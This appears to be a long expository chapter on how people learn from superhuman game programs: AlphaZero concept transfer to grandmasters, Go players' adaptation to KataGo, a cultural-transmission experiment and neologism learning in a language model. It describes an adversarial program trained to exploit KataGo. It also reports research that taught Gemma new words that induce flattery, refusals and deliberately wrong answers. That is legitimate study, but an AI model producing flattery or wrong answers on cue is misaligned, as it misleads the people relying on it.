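Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that players did not have, then tried to teach those ideas to four of the strongest players in the world (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. This was a harder task than the disguised-chemistry experiment, in which people learned a rule they already knew under another name.

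Much of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many close matches between human chess concepts and what AlphaZero's network came to represent during training. Schut and colleagues looked for the knowledge that only the machine had, written M − H.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search follows a promising line for some moves, uses the network to evaluate the position it reaches, and then updates its estimate of every move along the way. It returns more often to moves that keep leading to good positions, and AlphaZero plays the move that ranks best in the search.

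AlphaZero's search produces a tree of possible futures. One line in it is the continuation AlphaZero predicts if both sides play well, and the others are lines it examined and rated lower. Schut and colleagues' method compares the chosen line with the rejected ones, because the idea behind a plan should show up in the chosen line and be weaker or missing in the rest.

### From a plan to a vector

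Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a list of numbers. The researchers searched two layers, including layer 19, whose list has 16,384 numbers. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A direction is a list of weights, v, with one weight for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results should give a high total for positions where the concept is present. This is a strong assumption, and the method will miss any concept that the network stores in another way. But earlier work on many networks has found concepts stored as directions, and the researchers first checked that their method could recover known chess concepts from labelled positions.

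To find a new concept, they solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's list of numbers after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of a rejected line. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, which fits the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

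A made-up network with only three numbers per position shows how this works:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 2, 0, −1 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 3, −1, 0 |

Three zero weights would satisfy the inequality without distinguishing between the lines, so suppose that the chosen line has to win by at least 1 at each step. The weights (0.5, −0.5, 0) achieve this, with margins of 1 and 2. The weights (0.5, 0, 0) also achieve it, with margins of 1 and 1.5, and their absolute values add up to half as much, so the method drops the unneeded second weight.

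Because v has 16,384 numbers, one pair of lines would leave far too many possible answers. The researchers therefore also used rejected lines that branch off after one or more moves of the chosen line. Each adds more inequalities, which makes v less likely to capture noise or mix several ideas. They ignored pairs that AlphaZero rated about equal, since its choice might have been arbitrary. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

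They also selected starting positions to favour advanced ideas. They took two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, 75 rating points apart (enough for the stronger to score about 61 per cent against the weaker). They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions chose different moves, because those differences reflect what the program learned late.

A vector is no use to a chess player, so for each one the researchers searched for other positions in which the same v separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. These positions are concept prototypes, examples that show a machine concept especially clearly. In one of them, White's queen and rooks stand close to Black's weakened king, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook and attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to White's first row with Qc1, then moves its pieces to the other side of the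 board. The plan is slow and takes pressure off Black's king, but according to the paper it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

The method produces many vectors. Some represent ideas every player knows, and others fit only one position. Two filters removed nearly all the vectors.

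The teachability filter tests whether a weaker network can learn the concept from example positions, or prototypes. As the student, the researchers used the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program's first choice on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. This version could play chess but did not seem to know the concept. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measured how often the two agreed on the rest. Any training from a stronger player might help a little, so they trained a second student on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. A concept passed if the student trained on its prototypes did better.

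This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The remaining concepts were quick to learn. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on unseen prototypes as AlphaZero had only after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

The students who studied prototypes also improved more on ordinary positions than the students who had studied ordinary positions. So the prototypes taught something beyond the one concept, perhaps because they show more of how AlphaZero plays in general. That makes them useful for training, but it also makes it harder to conclude that a student who improves has learned one particular idea.

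The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted two sets of building blocks, one from each collection of games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set:

novelty = error when rebuilding v from human games − error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score stayed positive however many building blocks they allowed. This removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 initial vectors, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

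The researchers had some reason to expect new concepts in these layers. In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games vary in 8,269 independent directions, about 5 per cent more than the 7,857 for the same number of positions from grandmaster games. The raw positions vary almost equally (728 directions against 730), so the difference in layer 19 does not come simply from AlphaZero reaching more varied boards.

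But the filter only measures what appears in people's games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea yet rarely play it because it is risky or takes too long to calculate in a timed game. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly a matter of judgement, since a complex idea will nearly always resemble simpler ones that players have names for. Their score is a reasonable way to choose candidate ideas, but it can't show that nobody had thought of them before.

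### Four grandmasters and 103 puzzles

The four players who took part rank in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players, and all have held world championship titles. Schut and colleagues wanted players this strong because, with help, they might be able to learn an idea just beyond current human knowledge of chess, while weaker players might not.

In the first of the study's three phases, each grandmaster looked for the best move in four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. According to the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues, the players worked at home, with two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third.

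The players were given no explanation in words, no names for the concepts, and no indication of which puzzles belonged together. In ordinary chess training, a coach also gives a student several puzzles on one theme, but can usually say what the theme is.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% | 42% |
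| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% | 47% |

The preprint gave the fourth player's second score as 44 per cent, or 7 out of 16. The published table has 7 out of 15 but still lists a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits only the preprint's figure. Either way, the player solved one more puzzle than before. Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards.

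### One concept learned, one not

For one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles in the first phase and two of the four new ones in the third. Two of the first-phase puzzles illustrate what there was to learn.

In one position, the grandmaster suggested moving a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves it two squares further, to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. White has lost no time, because Black also spent a move on the pawn, and the only difference from the grandmaster's position is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

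That one square decides the game. A few moves later AlphaZero, playing White, lets Black take its queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. When players sacrifice a queen, it is normally for a quick win, but here White just carries on developing its pieces. White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be lost if the pawn hadn't moved there. Every player knows the trick of provoking a weakness, but one who hadn't seen the queen sacrifice coming would have no reason to want this weakness.

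In the other puzzle, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to d2. Five moves later it pushes a pawn from in front of its own king to b4, where Black's queen captures it with check. It then gives up a knight for a pawn, and the line ends with White ahead. The grandmaster missed this idea too. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the player sensibly explained that the queen move guards a pawn, stops a knight from advancing and supports b4, but called the b4 push "not natural".

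It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the shared element isn't immediately clear to a person. They write that the concept seems to involve exploiting weaknesses in the opponent's position for long-term or preventive ends, often by improving the placement of the pieces, but that would fit a lot of good chess. They also found links between the vector and labelled concepts, including "space", or control of territory, and recapturing pieces. The grandmaster may have sensed a pattern that nobody has put into words, or may have become readier to consider strange moves.

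The preprint by Schut and colleagues also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. In one puzzle the player found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance to g4 on move 33. In another, the player missed a pawn advance to a4 on move 18. The two moves are on opposite sides of the board and at different stages of the game. A player who understood the idea behind both moves should have found both, but could easily have found one without understanding it if that puzzle was easier. The published paper lists differences in puzzle difficulty, concepts that are hard to teach, and overthinking among the reasons for uneven results.

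### What the scores can support

Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average and call the gain statistically significant.

That standard error looks too small. The gains add up to 11 puzzles, from eight rises, three ties and two falls. Spread as evenly as possible, that is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one, which gives a standard error of about 0.32. An average gain of 0.85 would still be more than two and a half times as large, so luck remains an unlikely explanation for the whole rise. But the result is much less certain than the printed figure implies, and a less even spread would make it weaker still.

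The result for any one concept is weaker still. Suppose a player learned nothing and had a constant 25 per cent chance of solving each puzzle, the four players' overall rate in the first phase. That player would still go from solving none of four puzzles to solving at least two of four about one time in 12. The study covered 13 concepts, so one such improvement would not be surprising.

Even if the overall rise is real, its cause is unclear. The network students had a comparison group that studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, but the grandmasters had none, so we can't tell from their scores whether they learned particular concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style. A player who learned only to consider quiet moves and worry less about material might have improved just as much.

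Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, which they call priming. They reply that players at this level already search routinely for non-obvious ideas, so a hint to do so should have little effect. That is plausible, but one of the four had just scored zero out of 12, so a general adjustment could still have raised that player's score considerably. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could have added a simple control by also testing each player on a concept taught only to someone else. A larger rise on the player's own concepts would have pointed to specific learning, and an equal rise would have pointed to a change of style.

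Another problem is that the puzzles count agreement with AlphaZero as correct. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, so its move is usually a good standard, but a position can have two good moves, and a player who learns to guess AlphaZero's move has not necessarily learned to play better. Having players finish the game would test this more directly. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) does this, although it studies help with a single move rather than learning. Players took over a game just after a suggested move and finished it against a program. The experiment compares suggestions from human play, the chess engine Stockfish, and a method called Valuemax. If the grandmasters had played out their puzzles, a player who chose AlphaZero's move without understanding the plan, such as moving a bishop to g5 without being willing to give up the queen, would probably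 have gone wrong soon afterwards.

The study also has no delayed test, so it does not show whether the players remembered the ideas a month later or used them in tournaments. It does not cover weaker players either, who Schut and colleagues suspect would need a different kind of teaching. Ordinary players do seem to benefit from more familiar kinds of machine analysis. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) uses records from the chess site Lichess to estimate that analysing one lost game with an AI is associated with as large a rise in later accuracy as one standard deviation of playing strength. But players chose whether to analyse their games, and those who study their losses might have improved anyway.

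The grandmaster study is therefore good evidence that top players can come to agree with AlphaZero more often after studying its lines for about an hour with no explanation. It is suggestive evidence that they learned the particular concepts. The authors call it a proof of concept and say a larger study is needed before anyone draws statistical conclusions.

### Why strong players miss these moves

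Every idea in the bishop puzzle is familiar to grandmasters, who have long known how to provoke a weakness, sacrifice a queen and build up slowly. The combination surprised the grandmaster who was shown it. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero and people differ more in how they connect ideas to positions than in the ideas they have. People learn principles that are right most of the time, such as keeping the queen and guarding the king, and use them to choose which moves to consider. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

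They also suggest that AlphaZero's aim differs from a human player's. AlphaZero trained to find the best move, whereas people play to beat a person, who gets tired, runs short of time and makes mistakes. A slow plan that wins against perfect defence may be a poor choice against someone with three minutes left, so a player who declines AlphaZero's move hasn't always overlooked its strengths.

The researchers offer both points as speculation, and their evidence comes mostly from their reading of particular puzzles. The evidence does match the game in which AlphaGo put six stones on the second line, where players knew all the ideas but valued them differently from AlphaGo. If this is the usual pattern, M − H in chess consists largely of judgements about when known ideas apply. That would help explain how grandmasters could learn from so few examples, since they already knew most of the ideas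 they needed. It would also make the result less encouraging for fields in which a machine uses ideas that aren't built from ones people already know.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the idea that strong programs move away from human concepts. It analyses another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encode ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but this falls to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which drive its best play. Human concepts are therefore harder to find in the deeper layers, though this does not show that better ones have replaced them.

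Lomasov and colleagues also note that the grandmaster study used only standard chess. Their own network drops to near amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, which suggests that some of its skill depends on familiar set-ups. It is unknown whether AlphaZero's concepts, or the grandmasters' grasp of them, would carry over to Chess960.

### Later attempts

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, and the researchers withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. They published every puzzle, so another team could at least give the same ones to new players, with a control group. A team that wanted to extract new concepts could start from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. The researchers think the method might work on systems outside chess, but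 they did not test this.

Later work has focused mainly on explanations in words. Dharna and colleagues point out that models can now justify their moves in English, and hope that this will speed up human learning. The first careful measurements of the explanations a language model produces when simply asked are discouraging. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) showed eight language models some positions that followed an engine's best move and kept its advantage, and others that followed a weaker move. The models had to state a motif, a feature present in the good positions and absent from the bad ones, as a short program that returns true or false.

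Press and Golubev then tested each motif on 24 new positions: eight good, eight bad, and eight in which play began with the best move but a later mistake lost the advantage. A motif's score is its accuracy on its worst group. One motif from Claude Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. It fitted all the examples the model had seen, but it also fitted every position with a later mistake, so it scored zero. Average scores ranged from 3 to 17 per cent.

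Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has a language model propose motifs one at a time and keeps those that occur more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. To explain a move, it picks the motifs that best separate the good continuations from the bad. They report that BinProp raised scores for all eight models, to between 17 and 30 per cent, and that it also finds useful motifs in Go. These are large improvements on a demanding measure, but the scores are still below the roughly 35 per cent that a program would average by tossing a coin for every position.

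Unlike the grandmaster study, BinProp never looks inside the engine, and Press and Golubev do not claim that its motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning. A person can read every motif, but many describe things players have long known. Most of the models' lists include being ahead in material and having both bishops. A few motifs are stranger, such as one from GLM-5.2 that counts only the pieces in a small block at the centre of the board.

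Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with the ones the same models gave when simply asked. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.5 to 70.9, so an even split remains possible. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed 63 per cent of the time. As with the photographs of meals, the explanation people prefer may not be the one that helps them find the right answer.

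## How machine strategies spread among people

Unlike the grandmasters, who studied puzzles that researchers had picked for them, Go professionals mostly had to teach themselves. Before AlphaGo, according to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), they learned by reviewing leading players' tournament games and discussing them with one another. From 2017 they could also study with programs stronger than any person. In the interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver says that professionals now study the corner sequences AlphaGo Zero invented, and that these have become the norm in top competitions.

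### Better moves and newer ones

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for the effect of these programs in 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The player's move then got a score:

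decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gives its own move a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move 52 per cent, the player scores 97.

To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the database. They looked only at the first 60 moves:

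novelty = 60 − the number of that move

A game that leaves known paths at move 10 scores 50, and one that leaves them at move 25 scores 35.

Decision quality barely rose for 66 years, then climbed steeply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty had been slowly falling, because a growing database leaves fewer early sequences untried, but it rose sharply at the same time. Before the programs arrived, new moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. New moves then improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which cut the difference to 0.09.

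KataGo calculates the scores, and many professionals train with it, so they may score higher partly because they have picked up its mistakes. This probably explains little of the rise, because KataGo is so much stronger than any person. The study also lacks a comparison group of professionals without access to AI. The sudden change after decades of flat scores makes the programs the obvious cause, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether trying new moves made players better or merely came along with the improvement.

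### Memory or understanding

Players could have raised both scores by memorising what the programs do. Shin and colleagues checked for this in several ways:

- They removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total. The remaining moves had improved too.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had become new, so players could hardly have memorised an answer for the whole board. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
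- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would run out. These replies also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves by an AI to the database, dated just before the programs appeared, so that a move copied from those games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These checks make it unlikely that professionals were playing whole openings from memory. They are less able to rule out memorised corner sequences, because a game can be new as a whole while each corner follows a familiar pattern. A player may also have memorised KataGo's second choice, which counts as a departure from its best move.

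A Go player can still be playing good moves from memory at move 30, or even move 50. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. In the second, KataGo began one of the long corner sequences that came into Go with AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, by which time a quarter of the board was settled. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviews in *go lives*, says that Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo itself.

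Morse also says players learned from the programs that any pattern can be broken off early if the rest of the board justifies it, a lesson they could not learn by rote. They had expected to copy the programs' new patterns. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) offers some support. It uses KataGo's forecasts of who will own each point to measure how strongly the areas of a board depend on one another. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, players sustained more strongly linked positions after AI arrived, closer to those of the programs. Ordinary improvement would not produce this change, because links normally weaken as human players get stronger and leave beginners' local skirmishes behind. Memorised openings that lead to such positions could still account for some of it.

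### How much the openings changed

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. He tracked the first two moves of each game and measured how much the mix of pairs changed from one period to the next. Players have used only 256 of the 16,902 possible pairs. The change spiked in 2018 and then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. No new families of openings appeared, whereas players had transformed opening theory in the early twentieth century.

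Beheim's findings and those of Shin and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Most of the improvement may come from how players continue after the first two moves, although Beheim found a similar short spike in moves three to five. His measure also compares each year with the one before, so a low figure means that players have settled on their openings, which may be new ones. Players also had less to copy because programs that had taught themselves Go arrived at many openings people already used. Beheim suggests that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to players in 1916, but not necessarily in 2016.

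Professional Go players deferred to authority long before they had programs to copy. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a popular eighth move. The move had a respectable win rate, but it disappeared from professional play soon afterwards.

### A strategy passed down five generations

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a small-scale experiment, with 1,155 participants recruited online, on how machine discoveries spread and persist among people. An experiment is useful here because nobody can rerun the history of Go without AlphaGo for comparison.

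Each player made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes. Each link between nodes was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and players could see only the links leading out of the node they were on. To reach the 400-point links, they first had to accept at least three losses of 50. A cautious player who found a good pair of nodes and went back and forth between them could earn up to 10 × 200 = 2,000 points, while one who took the losses could earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. A player who averaged more than 2,000 had therefore found the better strategy.

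The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were all human. In the other fifteen, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, small neural networks that learned by trial and error. In five minutes, a person got through six practice networks and a machine about 1,000. The machines also settled on the cautious strategy at first, and dropped it only with further training.

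From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some might be machines, but not which. They watched the chosen player solve a network, repeated the moves, then tried the same network alone, and did this for four networks. Afterwards they solved four new networks for the next generation to watch, without explaining their moves. Because these networks were new, copying an earlier route didn't help unless they had learned the rule behind it.

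| | Human-only populations | Mixed populations |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy in use in the final generation | 1 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Estimated average score, second generation | 1,482 | 1,887 |
| Estimated average score, final generation | 1,586 | 1,815 |
| People who could state the strategy after learning from others | 1.9% | 39.8% |

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the strategy unaided, and four others learned it from that person. In every mixed population, at least one person learned it from the machines. The strategy lasted through all the generations in nine of the mixed populations and died out in six. In the second generation, 90 per cent of people in the mixed populations chose a machine as their teacher. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine.

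Saying that the strategy "lasted" overstates some of these results. Brinkmann and colleagues counted a generation as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so one person in eight was enough. The mixed populations' final average of 1,815 points is below what a cautious player could earn on a good network. Their lead over the human-only populations shrank from 405 points to 229 as their own scores fell and the human-only populations improved.

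The written answers are better evidence that people understood the idea. Players described their approach before and after learning from others, and knew that the next generation wouldn't read their descriptions. In the mixed populations, 2.7 per cent mentioned accepting losses on purpose before they had watched anyone, and about 30 to 50 per cent of each generation did so afterwards. One cautious player wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all". The percentages don't show whether the players who never mentioned losses hadn't learned the strategy or could use it without putting it into words.

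### When a machine's strategy lasts

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine can permanently change how people solve a problem if its strategy is hard for people to discover, easy enough to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do.

The researchers' ten rounds of pilot tests show how hard it was to meet these conditions together. In an early version, only 4 of 10 people could carry out or describe the strategy after reading it in plain words, and making the text more prominent in a later version brought no significant improvement. People also struggled when they had to take an exact number of large losses. But in some easier versions, a few people worked out the strategy by themselves. The final rule was to take a loss whenever one was available, and the researchers removed the roughly 9 per cent of networks where caution worked better. Because they adjusted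 the task until it met their conditions, the experiment shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but it doesn't show how often they will do so.

A computer simulation varied more widely how hard the best strategy was to find. Simulated players used one of three strategies, worth on average 600, 1,400 or 2,200 points, and tried something new in about half of their practice tasks. Machines were 1,000 times as likely as people to find the best strategy. If a person finds it in one of every 1,000 tries, a human-only population, which makes about 56 tries in five generations, has roughly a 5 per cent chance of finding it, while the machines in a mixed population are practically certain to. If people found it in one try in ten, they would hardly need the machines, and if it were hard enough to find, the machines would miss it too.

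In a simulation, the machines' strategy survived when players learned from the best of five predecessors, as long as copying was fairly reliable. It almost always disappeared when they learned from a predecessor chosen at random. The researchers set the reliability of copying themselves, so the simulation cannot show how reliably real people copy, but it explains why it matters that learners can see who has succeeded. People in the experiment had an exact score for every possible teacher, which is rare outside games.

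Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold as a contrasting case. AlphaFold is a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It is far better at this than people and its success is easy to see, but they argue that it has not yet given anyone a new intuition for how proteins fold. If AlphaFold disappeared, scientists would keep the structures it had already predicted but would be no better at working out new ones themselves.

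In February 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 Go games against KataGo without computer help during play. He also beat Leela Zero, another strong program. Researchers, including Pelrine, had trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it learned to exploit KataGo's misjudgment of large groups of stones that form a ring. Pelrine studied the program's games and learned to surround such a group slowly while drawing KataGo's moves to other parts of the board. People had played these programs for years without finding the weakness, but Pelrine was able to learn how to exploit it after a machine had exposed it.

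Pelrine learned more about certain programs than about Go. A reasonable human player would notice the ring closing, and the program that discovered the trick loses to ordinary amateurs. Morse tells Lantz that KataGo's developers like to train it on positions it misreads, so an exploit may work only until the next version.

### What copying leaves out

People can learn a working strategy by copying it, without an explanation. After watching four examples and practising on each, players in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment applied a strategy to networks they had never seen. In the pilots, telling people the rule was often not enough. People may learn a simple strategy better by watching someone succeed and then trying it than from a description.

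People who learn the strategy this way do not learn when it stops working. One pilot still included networks where taking losses was the worse choice. Those networks confused people, and only 7 of 20 learned the strategy. Someone who knew that losses were worth taking only when they led to bigger gains could have looked for the exceptions.

Shin Jin-seo had a similar problem in his first game against KataGo, whose second move was an unusual approach to his corner. He thought the move might have been a one-point mistake, but told Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, that it made a month of preparation useless. He lost that game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes Park Jung-sang, a commentator and professional player, as saying that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would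 have been difficult. Three games are a small sample, though, and Shin Jin-seo said he was not confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones. Morse also thinks the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games.

Some players feel that they lose something by copying AI's moves, even when it works. In a magazine article that towforce (2026) quotes in the forum post *Article*, Lee Sedol says he learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. According to the same article, even Shin Jin-seo does not understand all of AI's moves.

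Morse's account of the 2026 match suggests that people have not learned to judge the size of a lead nearly as well as KataGo does. In his opinion, Shin Jin-seo was better than KataGo at working out sequences of moves in all three games. But Shin might follow two lines to their ends, find himself ahead in both, and be unable to tell whether he was winning by nine points or by seven. A player who studies with KataGo can see its point estimate for any position without learning how KataGo reached it.

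## Shared words and two-way explanation

The grandmasters had no names for the ideas behind AlphaZero's good moves. Chess players can discuss a fork, an attack on two pieces at once, because they share a word for it, but they have no word for whatever linked AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 with its quiet queen move to d2. Been Kim, a co-author of the grandmaster study, has since worked with colleagues on two remedies: new words that people and language models can share, and models that teach through conversation.

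### Why existing words may not fit

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a human word for a machine concept can mislead. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment, even on texts that nobody has tried. Hewitt and colleagues would label it "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that the human and machine concepts overlap but probably differ in ways nobody has found yet.

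They also think that words help people find a useful level of detail. The complete record of a network's calculations is exact, but nobody can take it in. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for position" is easy to remember, but too vague to predict a move. Words that catch on, such as "doomscroll", fall between these extremes. They also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

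Some people object that machines will come to share human concepts as they grow larger and better. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between human and machine concepts may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human ability, but should widen as machines pass it. Others think a complete map of a network's parts would make new words unnecessary. The reply is that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still do not understand how the worm works.

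A harder objection is that people already have enough words, since a longer description can convey any new idea. The paper accepts that such descriptions may be possible but says they would be too cumbersome to use in conversation or combine with other ideas. This gives up much of the title's claim, because if a paragraph of ordinary English can explain a machine concept, people can understand it with their existing vocabulary, and a new word only saves effort. The saving can be large, as it was with the term "parent" in the logic programs about family relations. But new terms slowed Lage and colleagues' readers more than any other kind of complexity did.

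### Teaching a model a new word

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding, and its calculations start from these lists. In neologism learning, researchers add one new list and leave the rest of the model alone. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, give the method its first thorough test, which Hewitt and colleagues published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. It has four steps:

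1. Add a word to the model's vocabulary, and start it with the embedding of an ordinary word unrelated to the concept, such as "accurate".
2. Collect questions, each with an answer that shows the concept and one that does not. To teach brevity, the first might be a single sentence and the second the model's usual long reply.
3. Add a request to each question: "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap.
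4. Adjust the new word's numbers until the model tends to produce the first kind of answer. Every other number in the model stays frozen.

In symbols, the researchers choose the new embedding e to

minimise the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻) over all the examples

Here x is a question with the request added, y⁺ is the answer that shows the concept, and y⁻ is the model's usual answer. The loss L is low when the model gives y⁺ a much higher probability than y⁻, and a higher probability than it gave y⁺ before training. Without the new word in the prompt, the model behaves exactly as before, so everything it has learned about the concept is stored in one list of numbers.

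Hewitt and colleagues taught seven simple concepts to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. Each word had 2,100 training examples, and the researchers tested it on 100 other questions. They measured success by how far the word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training answers:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) ÷ (score of the training answers − usual score)

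Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the "single sentence" concept averaged 1.2, a gap of 41.7. A word that brought the average down to 15.8 sentences would close 65 per cent of that gap (27.1 ÷ 41.7), and the trained word closed 98 per cent.

### Asking what the word means

The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant. They had given it examples of the concept but no definition, and its answers were often sensible. For the word that produces wrong answers, it wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

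A model can also make up a definition, so Hewitt and colleagues checked the answers with what they call plug-in evaluation. They put Gemma's definition or synonym into the prompt in place of the new word, and measured whether it had the same effect. For the longer definitions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies into one instruction. The table gives the share of the gap closed:

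| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, but they may not all be Gemma's own account of what it learned. Gemma wrote its replies with the new word in the prompt, so the replies could show the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", where Gemini may have noticed that Gemma kept using the word.

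A description can also score well without being right. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters, and to misspell things. It closed 127 per cent of the gap, because gibberish is very wrong. But someone who read it would expect gibberish and be surprised by a fluent answer with a false date.

The synonyms have a different problem, which is that some of them may reflect a word's initial embedding rather than what training added. Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical", and that word's embedding started as a copy of the one for "accurate". Its synonyms for the word for frequent use of "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and that word's embedding started as a copy of the one for "single".

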